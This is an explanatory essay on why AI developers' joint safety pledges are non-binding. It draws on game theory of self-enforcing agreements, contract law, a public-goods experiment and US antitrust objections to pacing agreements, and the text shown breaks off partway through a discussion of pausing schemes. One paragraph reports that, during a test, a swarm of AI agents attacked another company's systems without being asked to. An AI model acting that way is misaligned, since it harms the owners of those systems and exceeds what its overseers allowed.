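# Enforceable contracts and self-enforcing agreements: why AI developers rely on non-binding safety pledges

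## Self-enforcing agreements, enforceable contracts and the pledges AI developers make

A self-enforcing agreement holds only because each party prefers keeping it to breaking or leaving it. If a party breaks an enforceable contract, a court or arbitrator will make that party keep its promise or pay damages. Sovereign states mostly have to rely on self-enforcing agreements, because no court has power over them without their consent. Companies that want more than each other's word can sign an enforceable contract, as they routinely do for office leases, cloud computing and mergers.

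Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sign ordinary commercial contracts, but their joint safety pledges are not legally binding. Between July 2023 and November 2026, the leading frontier developers, meaning the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, signed four collective pledges on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and hiring outside auditors. All four are voluntary, and no developer can sue another for ignoring them. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies went further and agreed publicly that the industry should slow down, again without signing a contract.

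### Agreements with no enforcer

The economist Lester Telser gave the usual definition in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). A self-enforcing agreement between two parties stays in force as long as each believes it is better off continuing than stopping. Only the parties judge whether someone has broken the terms, and a party that discovers a violation has no remedy except to end the agreement. No third party sets damages.

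That remedy is enough only if the violator would lose more than it gains by cheating. A supplier who could gain an extra $100,000 by shipping inferior goods once will ship good ones if the customer's future orders are worth more than that. But if both sides know which order will be the last, the supplier has nothing to lose by cheating on it. The customer expects this, so the supplier gains nothing by behaving well on the order before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Telser concluded that such an agreement can survive only if the parties are never sure that they have reached the end of their dealings.

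Telser was writing about trade, where lawsuits are possible but expensive. Economists who study treaties, including Scott Barrett, took up the idea in the 1990s because states face a harder problem. When a treaty partner cheats, a government often has no court to turn to, so treaty drafters have to find terms that members will want to keep.

Self-enforcing agreements have to solve two problems, compliance and participation. Compliance means keeping to an agreement after joining it. Participation means joining and, since states can usually withdraw, staying in. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had trouble with both. The United States signed it but never ratified it, which was a failure of participation. Canada ratified it but failed to comply, letting its emissions run far above its target, and then escaped the problem by withdrawing. Solving one problem can also worsen the other,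 since a heavier penalty for cheating encourages members to comply but discourages outsiders from joining. An entry threshold helps with participation. Under this clause, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number of parties have joined.

Both problems would arise under a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models. A signatory might train a stronger model in secret, and a developer that never signed could use the time to overtake the others. The temptation depends on how much the winner stands to gain. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, draws on a formal model of a two-player AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, a larger advantage for the winner shrinks the range of cases where any agreement is rational. Telser's point about the last order also applies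 here, because a developer that expects the race to end with one decisive winner has less reason to care about its rivals' goodwill afterwards.

### What makes a promise between companies a contract

In the United States, contract law is mainly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which courts cite widely, summarizes its common core. Four requirements matter most for a promise between companies.

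The first requirement of an enforceable contract is that the parties intend to be bound. Courts do not require an agreement to say that the parties accept legal liability, but they will normally respect a clear statement that the parties accept none. Signing any contract is voluntary, but when governments and companies describe a safety pledge as "voluntary", they mean that keeping it is voluntary as well.

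The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy would fit. A judge would have very little basis for deciding either question if a developer had promised only to maintain "strong safeguards", but would have plenty if it had promised to run a named set of tests before releasing any model above a stated size and to send the results to the other party within thirty days.

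A contract also requires what lawyers call consideration, meaning that each side gives something in order to get what the other side gives. This doesn't have to be money. Two rivals who tell each other "I will test my models if you promise to test yours" meet the requirement by exchanging promises, but a company that announces what it is going to do anyway does not. Courts make an exception where someone reasonably relied on a one-sided promise and would suffer an injustice if it were broken. A developer that slowed down because its rival had publicly promised to do so might try that argument, but it would have a hard time if the rival had called its promise voluntary from the start.

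Finally, the purpose has to be lawful. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to do something the law forbids, and a standard example is an agreement between competitors in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, warns that pacing agreements raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because a court could see them as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation.

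If a party breaks a promise that meets all of these requirements, the other party can sue. The normal remedy is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been had the promisor performed. The injured party must prove its loss with reasonable certainty. If money would be inadequate, a court may order the promisor to perform. The parties can also fix a sum in advance, provided that it is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment. They can also agree to send disputes to an arbitrator. The right to enforce belongs to the other party, and sometimes to outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit, so a safety contract between two developers would primarily let each of them police the other.

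A pledge that is not a contract can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives consumers about its own practices. But because this power targets deception, a company that openly drops a promise may well escape a penalty.

### The four collective pledges

| Pledge | Who promised | To whom | Main content | Legal force |
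|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies; others joined later | The Biden administration and the public | Testing before release, security, labelling of AI-generated content | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies from several regions; others joined later | The British and South Korean governments and the public | A published safety framework from each company, with risk thresholds | Voluntary |
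| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Six US companies | The Trump administration and the public | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies, alongside several governments | One another and the public | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutdown of failing systems | Non-binding |

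The seven companies that made pledges in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have internal and outside experts test new models before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They meant the commitments as a stopgap until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

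The most demanding promise in the four pledges is in the Seoul commitments, where each company undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets those thresholds itself, in a framework that it writes and can change. The pledge also has no enforcer. Anthropic, one of the signatories, in effect asked for one in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which welcomed the commitments of "over 16" companies to follow safety plans and added that governments need to enforce the transparency of those plans.

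The Accord of September 2026 is more detailed about who inside a company should do what. President Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure its models do not break into computer systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again. A committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

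Nothing in these four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release a model. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, and will instead meet regularly to work out standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It is voluntary and brings no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

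On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make the pledges more definite, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. The wording on the board committee is much weaker, because a company would not break its pledge if the committee first met in March.

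The Accord falls short of a contract because its terms are vague and its signatories do not exchange promises. The vague terms are easier to fix, as the December dates show, while the lack of an exchange is more fundamental. According to the passages that The Western Journal quotes, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and is committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A signatory that means this would continue its audits even if the other five dropped theirs. It is therefore not making its promise in return for theirs, and on this reading the Accord is six separate statements of intent in one document. The signatories do envisage something firmer, but in the form of "laws or regulations" that might one day codify the same steps.

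Developers will still sign contracts to keep the Accord. One that hires an auditor will presumably sign an ordinary service agreement, with fees and duties that a court can enforce. The sums may be large. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, puts the company's payments to the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work at $1 billion over five years. Such a contract is between a developer and its supplier, and the two can agree to end it early without a rival developer's consent.

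Both governments and companies signed the Paris declaration. BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet, lists the signatories as Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also lists Japan as an initial signatory and Microsoft as one of the companies. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents, and shut systems down when failures threaten to spread. The signatories will also work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models.

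Global News describes the text as a "non-binding communiqué" and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, who does not object to its content but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. His concern is compliance, but participation is also a problem. BetaKit notes that the governments of the United States and China had not signed at the launch, and neither had Google or Meta. Both companies had signed the Accord six weeks earlier. Neither document is binding, so the threat of a lawsuit can hardly explain why they signed one and not the other.

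### Amodei's three steps

Audits and early warnings leave each developer free to move as fast as it likes. The best-known proposal to change that came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. His second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He argued that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so, but he did not call for a halt to training.

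Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the step called "Embedded Evaluators", each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and considers it the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

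"Democratic Coordination" is the step closest to a pacing agreement. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Holland & Knight, the limits Amodei has in mind could apply to training compute, to the training runs themselves, or to the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. In the remaining step, "Global Coordination", the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. They would have to be self-enforcing, like other treaties between great powers.

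Amodei discusses antitrust only briefly in the essay. He writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote, which Holland & Knight quotes, describes this support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Commentators have tended to leave out mediation. For instance, Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads Amodei as asking for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. The footnote leaves open whether government mediation might be enough. On either reading, Amodei wants the government involved before the companies agree on limits, and he does not suggest that they sign first and defend the agreement in court.

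His competitors replied within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised embedded evaluators too, saying "we will do the same". Musk posted "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Altman's reply probably wasn't the acceptance of an offer in law, because Anthropic had already committed itself whatever OpenAI did, and so asked for nothing in return. If OpenAI dropped its evaluators, Anthropic could complain in public or drop its own, which are the remedies Telser described.

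Amodei does not think such promises will be enough. In a passage of the essay that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A contract would not solve this participation problem, since it binds only those who sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic. He also outlined legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, and limits on self-improvement and pace. In the meantime, Anthropic has taken first steps of its own towards following the framework, and he hopes to "formalize" these steps over time.

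The developers' proposals move from unilateral pledges to statutes and then to treaties. They leave out contracts between developers, though companies normally use contracts when they want to rely on each other, and none of the promises made since 2023 is one. Two developers could in principle take the Accord's four layers, add dates, an arbitrator and an agreed sum for breach, and sign. They could try to do the same with a limit on pace, at greater legal risk. The reason they haven't may be antitrust law, their directors' duties to shareholders, a wish to stay free to change their minds, or doubt that a court could judge such a contract well.

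## What court enforcement changes in the theory, and what it leaves unchanged

Those reasons matter only if a binding contract would achieve something. To see how much it could achieve, suppose there are five frontier developers, and each can either carry on as before or restrain itself, for example by holding back its next model until outsiders have tested it. Restraint costs a developer 10 units of profit. It also lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, and that reduction in risk is worth 4 units to each of the five, including the developer that restrained itself.

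| Developers restraining themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

A developer that restrains itself gives up 10 and gets 4 back, so it is worse off by 6 whatever the other four do. Yet all five prefer joint restraint, which gives each a net gain of 10, to no restraint. Economists call this a public goods problem because developers that don't restrain themselves still benefit when others do.

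### Compliance

Suppose all five developers have promised restraint and no court can enforce the promise. A lone defector gets 16 instead of 10. If the developers face this choice only once, each will defect. If they face it every year, the other four can retaliate by abandoning restraint permanently, so the defector gets 16 in the first year and 0 every year after.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A payoff of 10 every year is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, so the developer does at least as well by keeping the promise if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 16, which is true when δ is 0.375 or more.

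A company that plans even a few years ahead should meet that threshold, but the threshold rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. In *On International Cooperation*, a review of the theory of climate treaties, Harstad (2024) points out that a defector can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the defection. If that takes two years, the defector gets 16 in each of them, and δ has to be at least 0.61. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in small groups. When only three developers restrain themselves, each gets 2 a year and could get 8 by defecting, so δ has to be at least 0.75.

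With a court, developers no longer need this patience. A developer gains 6 in the year it defects, so an expected penalty of 6 cancels the gain. A fine of 20 is just enough if the others can prove a breach 30% of the time. The fine works equally well in groups of three and five, and it still works in the last year of the agreement, when the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

The fine has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm. The other four developers lose 4 each from one defection, or 16 in total, and a court might well accept a fine of 20. But if they could prove a breach only 10% of the time, they would need a fine of 60, nearly four times the harm, and a court would probably strike it down.

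Court enforcement matters most when one defection could decide a race. Suppose a developer that defects for one year gets 16 that year and a permanent lead worth at least 10 a year afterwards, while it would get 10 every year by keeping its promise. No discount factor is high enough to prevent defection, because the other developers can no longer punish the winner. The same is true if defecting brings only a 50% chance of the lead, provided the lead is worth 20 a year.

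Even when retaliation has no force, a court could give the contract some by fining the winner or ordering the training run stopped. The fine would have to grow with the prize. If defecting brings the usual gain of 6 plus a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 300, the expected penalty has to rise from 6 to 36. At the same 30% chance of proof, the fine has to rise from 20 to 120. An order that stopped the run in time would avoid the problem of setting the right fine.

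### Participation

A developer cannot breach a contract it never signed. Economists who study treaties have a standard test, borrowed from work on cartels, for whether parties will sign and stay. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used this kind of reasoning to reach a pessimistic conclusion about treaties among many countries.

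In the example, a developer that leaves an agreement of all five gets 16 instead of 10, because the remaining four still earn 6 each by continuing their restraint. A developer that leaves an agreement of four gets 12 instead of 6, because the remaining three still earn 2 each by continuing. But if one of three leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop, and the developer that left gets 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join the three, because its payoff would fall from 12 to 6. Three is therefore the only stable size at which anyone shows restraint, and it produces a total payoff of 30 out of a possible 50.

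Making the agreement an enforceable contract changes none of these numbers. The calculation already assumes that every member does what it agreed to do, and a court can only compel members to do that. The two outsiders still get 12 each, because the court cannot hold them to an agreement they did not join.

*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) makes the general version of this argument. The Coase theorem holds that people who can enforce their agreements at no cost will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson object that if agreements are truly voluntary, people can also stay out of the bargaining. In their model, each player first decides separately whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs rule out the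 efficient one. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game as an experiment, players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups.

Companies rarely meet this problem in everyday contracts, because a customer that refuses to sign a supply contract doesn't get the goods. A safety agreement between only two developers would also avoid it, because if one refused to sign, there would be no agreement for it to benefit from. With three or more developers, the others may go ahead without the one that refuses, and it can still benefit from their agreement.

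The stable number in the example is three because that is the smallest number of developers whose joint restraint gives each of them a gain larger than its loss from taking part (12 against 10). If each act of restraint were worth 3 instead of 4, the stable number would be four. Harstad works through a standard climate model in which countries choose how deeply to cut emissions and each further cut costs more than the last. In that model, the stable coalition has at most three members whatever the costs and benefits of cutting, because larger coalitions require deeper cuts. In the model's units, a member of a coalition of m countries gets (m − 1)²/2 by staying and (m − 1)(m − 2) by leaving. Both are 2 in a coalition of three, but in a coalition of four a country gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. Real treaties often have many more members, which economists have called the paradox of international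 agreements.

### Entry thresholds

The developers could try an entry threshold of five, so that the contract binds nobody unless five sign. A developer that refused to sign would then get 0 instead of 16, while one that signed with the others would get 10. Economists call this an assurance contract. Many crowdfunding campaigns use the same device, returning everyone's money if they miss their target.

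The weakness of this contract is that the other four developers can replace it after one refuses. They can still earn 6 each by restraining themselves, which is better than 0, so they have good reason to sign a new contract without the holdout. The holdout then gets its 16 after all. A developer that foresees this will refuse. The same reasoning applies to the contract among four, but not to one among three, because another refusal would leave only two developers, who can't gain from restraint.

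The four also can't solve this by promising one another never to sign without the fifth, because the parties to a contract can normally cancel it if they all agree, and once the fifth had refused, all four would want to cancel. A variant called the dominant assurance contract adds a sponsor who pays the signatories a bonus if the threshold is missed. This helps when developers hesitate because they doubt that the others will sign, but it doesn't deter a holdout that expects the others to sign a smaller deal.

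The argument depends on the four signatories being willing to go ahead without the fifth, and in a race they may not be. The example assumes that an unrestrained developer does its rivals no harm. If it instead took business worth 7 from each rival that was holding back, four signatories would get −1 each. They would then refuse to proceed without the fifth, and the threshold of five would work. But a developer that signed and then defected would get 44 (the original 16 plus 7 from each of four rivals), and the expected penalty needed to stop it would rise from 6 to 34.

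So fiercer competition can turn a participation problem into a compliance problem, which a court can help with. It also means that any one developer that cannot or will not sign, perhaps because its government forbids it, would block the whole agreement.

### Side payments

Developers could also use the contract to pay one another for signing, but this fails when they are all alike. Joint restraint by all five is worth 50 in total. Each developer would get 16 by staying out while the other four went ahead with the contract, so each can demand 16 to sign. These demands add up to 80, which is more than the 50 available. A contract among four fails for the same reason, because its members earn 24 in total but could demand 12 each, or 48.

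Payments are more useful when the parties differ. Harstad cites research in which transfers allow large coalitions to form among very unequal countries. Similarly, a developer with much to lose from a disaster might pay a rival with less to lose, if the developer gained more from the rival's cooperation than the rival gave up.

Outside money would work even among identical developers. A government that paid each of the five signatories 6, or 30 in all, would make signing as attractive as staying out. It could instead impose a charge of 6 on every developer that stayed out, the same amount that deters a signatory from defecting. Developers cannot impose that charge on a non-signatory by contract, but a legislature can, which is the advantage Amodei sees in regulation over voluntary cooperation. Dixit and Olson also turn to coercion and outline a form that would restore efficiency.

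### Models in which larger agreements hold

The pessimistic results assume that when one member leaves, the others stay together. Chander and Tulkens, the best-known critics of this approach, base their theory on the core, the set of outcomes that no group of members could improve on by breaking away. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1994), they assume that a departure dissolves the coalition and everyone left behind acts alone.

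On that assumption, the agreement among all five developers is stable. Each developer gets 10 by staying. If one leaves, the other four give up their restraint, so it gets 0 instead of the 16 it would get if they continued. Leaving as a group doesn't help either. Three developers that left together and restrained themselves would get 2 each, and four would get 6 each.

The remaining four would each lose 6 by dissolving the coalition, but Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, argues that doing so is in their interest if they look far enough ahead. Coalitions in his model can break up and merge freely, and their members care about what they earn once this process ends, not along the way. The four accept a temporary loss because they expect everyone to come back together.

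In the example, four developers that carry on without the fifth get 6 a year. If they give up restraint for one year and this brings the fifth back, they get 0 that year and then 10 a year, which is better only if they are patient enough that δ is at least 0.6. Without a court, they needed a δ of only 0.375 to hold one another to the agreement. A court can't make up for a lack of patience here, because the four are free to keep their smaller agreement or drop it.

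Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, treat the two approaches as competing concepts of stability. The approaches differ over how the remaining members would respond to a departure. Harstad describes intermediate models, in which a member expects its exit to trigger some further exits. In the climate model above, this expectation makes a coalition of five stable, because a country that leaves expects the remaining four to shrink to three. The same expectation narrowly fails to stabilize an agreement among the five developers, because a developer that left would get 12 as an outsider to an agreement of three, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying.

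Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, describe another way large agreements can form. Countries in their model both pollute and invest in clean technology. If a treaty can cover both emissions and investment, most countries stay out and enjoy the benefits, as in the simpler models. If it can cover only emissions, many more may join.

Short climate treaties create what economists call a hold-up problem. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will expect it to make larger cuts in the next round of negotiations. Countries anticipate this and invest too little when a new round is close. A long treaty avoids the problem, but if an expected member stays out, the coalition may prefer a short treaty so that it can negotiate again when that country returns. Members invest less under the short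 treaty, so a country that stays out gains less from their efforts and may decide to join.

According to Harstad's summary, the largest coalition that no country would want to leave has 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) members, where χ measures how expensive clean investment is compared with using less energy. If δ is 0.9 and χ is 1.2, the coalition has nine members. As investment becomes very expensive, the number falls toward three. The threat of a short treaty must also be believable, and it isn't if the coalition is so large that one missing member is hardly worth waiting for.

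This mechanism needs members that can make long-term commitments, and courts make that easier for companies than it is for states. But a contract that also fixed how much each developer must invest, say in safety research, would remove the hold-up problem and with it the reason to join. More complete enforcement could therefore reduce the number of signatories.

The result also depends on which clean technologies are available. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second one that takes less time to build. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem stops mattering and large coalitions are no longer stable. It is hard to say which version a pacing agreement would resemble, because data centres take years to build but developers can change their training methods much faster.

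### An experiment on joining an enforcing institution

Theory alone doesn't settle whether people would go ahead without a holdout. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam with groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points, the same ratio as in the developer example, where spending 10 gives everyone 4. In another version, it gave every player 0.65.

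Before contributing, players said whether they would bind themselves to contribute everything. Those who were willing learned how many others were too, then voted on whether to form an institution that would hold them to it. If the vote was unanimous, the members split a cost of 2 points, and each member's full 20 points went into the pot automatically. Players who stayed out could contribute any amount, including nothing. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, and control groups played the same game with no institution to join. In all, 164 people took part.

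Automatic contributions work like a perfect court, so the only open question was whether players would join. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran an extra version in which members could hold back points but paid a penalty if they did. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise not significantly different.

| | Each point pays 0.4 | Each point pays 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest institution whose members gain | 3 members | 2 members |
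| Rounds in which an institution formed | 95 of 220 | 132 of 220 |
| Share of those institutions with all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval rate when three players were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Approval rate when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option of an institution | 10.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Average contribution in the control groups | 5.0 points | 12.4 points |

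If players cared only about their own points, the 0.4 version should have produced institutions of three, with the fourth player benefiting without contributing. That rarely happened. When exactly three players were willing to join, they could have earned about 23.3 points each by forming the institution, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, but they turned it down 77% of the time. They apparently preferred giving up their own gain to letting the fourth player earn 44.

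Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unfairness. They calculate that in the 0.4 version, a player rejects an institution of three if being one point behind the others, on average, feels at least as bad as losing 0.48 points. In the 0.65 version, the threshold is 2.23 points, because members of a partial institution earn more and so lose more by refusing. Players did approve institutions of three more often in that version.

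These refusals suggest that entry thresholds can work. In theory, a group's threat not to proceed without the last member is empty if the group would gain by proceeding. In the laboratory, people carried out the threat, and full institutions became more common over time. In the last five rounds of the 0.4 version, the players approved 94% of the institutions that all four were willing to join. But the refusals also had a downside. In more than half of that version's rounds, no institution formed, and players contributed only 4.2 points on average in those rounds. The option of forming an institution still doubled contributions overall. In the 0.65 version, where people contributed a lot anyway, the increase was too small to be statistically significant.

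Fairness may not be the whole explanation, because each group played 20 rounds and refusing a partial deal could also teach the holdout to join next time. Average contributions in the 0.4 version fell from 15.3 points in round 18 to 11 in the last round, when a refusal could no longer affect later play, which fits this explanation. Developers in a race that one of them might soon win would have fewer chances to teach a holdout. Their boards might also mind unfairness less than the players did, and accept a small gain even if a rival gained more. The ten companies that signed the Paris declaration went ahead without Google and Meta, but they gave up little by signing a non-binding text, so their decision is weak evidence of what they would do if restraint meant giving up a lot.

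## The view that antitrust law stands in the way

The example of the five developers assumed that a court would enforce their contract. Several antitrust lawyers doubt that a court would do so if the contract limited how fast developers could improve or release their models, and they think signing such a contract would be dangerous. If they are right, this would largely explain why no developer has signed one.

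Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, makes the fullest case for this view. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike Anthropic's later promise of embedded evaluators, this statement depended on what its rivals did. That condition makes it more like both the exchange of promises that contract law requires and the agreements between competitors that antitrust law restricts.

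### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw most commerce, since a company that promises its goods to one buyer can no longer sell them to another. The Supreme Court therefore applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

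Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. This usually means years of argument about the market, the companies' shares of it and their reasons for the restraint. But some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them by type, without examining their effects or motives. Most are horizontal agreements, made between competitors at the same level of a market, such as agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Limiting output is included because it does the same damage as fixing prices. If all the sellers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers compete for what is left and the price goes up.

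A pacing agreement looks a lot like a limit on output, because the developers would be agreeing to release fewer or weaker models than they would if each acted alone. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reaches a similar conclusion by treating a joint refusal to produce certain products as a boycott, which is also usually per se illegal.

Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" under the per se rule. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and the Court made one in that case. It applied the rule of reason to a limit on how many football games colleges could sell to television, because competing teams can't offer a league at all unless they agree on some rules. It still found the limit illegal. Frontier developers would struggle to use the same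 exception, since each can build and sell a model without help from its rivals.

The wording of an agreement also affects how a court classifies it. Holland & Knight expect a court to view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. They also point out that embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate. The antitrust objection is therefore strongest against limits on pace, and much weaker against many of the promises developers have made so far.

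### Why safety is a weak defence

Developers would want to argue in court that they slowed down to prevent a disaster. The main obstacle to that defense is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society said that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to offer low prices and then do shoddy work that endangered the public.

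The Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, including in the safety of goods and services as well as their price. Under the rule of reason, a court can consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good for a particular industry, so people who believe their industry is an exception have to persuade Congress.

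The decision limits how much developers defending a pacing agreement could gain by avoiding the per se rule. A court applying that rule would not consider their safety argument at all, and one applying the rule of reason would consider only benefits to competition, while the usual argument for pacing is that competition has become dangerous. Developers could instead argue, for example, that customers want safer models and that common standards help them compare products. That might justify shared tests, but it is harder to see how it would justify a joint limit on training.

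A good cause is not much of a defence either. Holland & Knight cite FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), in which lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held the boycott per se illegal, even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones had improved the defence of the poor.

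Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people outside the transaction. The engineers in Professional Engineers could have made a similar argument, because a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. To treat AI differently, a court would have to rely mostly on the scale of the disaster, and the reasoning in that case has no obvious exception for scale.

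The Institute for Law & AI's paper suggests a way to avoid the per se rule. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to the ethical standards of professions such as medicine and law. To qualify, a standard would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. Coming from a professional body is not enough by itself, since the engineers' society was one and lost its case. A professional rule against building unsafe AI might meet all three conditions, but a cap on the size of training runs probably wouldn't, because it limits output directly. The paper claims only that there is a plausible argument for using the rule of reason, not that the standard would survive it.

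### Four versions of a pause

Developers' antitrust risk depends on how they arrange the pause. The most developed proposal is the coordinated pausing scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize the scheme.

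Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to stop and faces only public pressure to do so. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because section 1 requires an agreement and a company that stops on its own hasn't made one. The same holds if several developers stop at about the same time because each is watching the others. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement.

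But voluntary pausing has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, as Felstead notes, and none could be confident that the others would follow if it did.

A formal pausing agreement addresses that worry by having the developers promise one another to stop. It also carries the most antitrust risk, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. A court could treat this as a "naked" restriction of output, meaning one that isn't part of a wider joint project, and condemn it per se.

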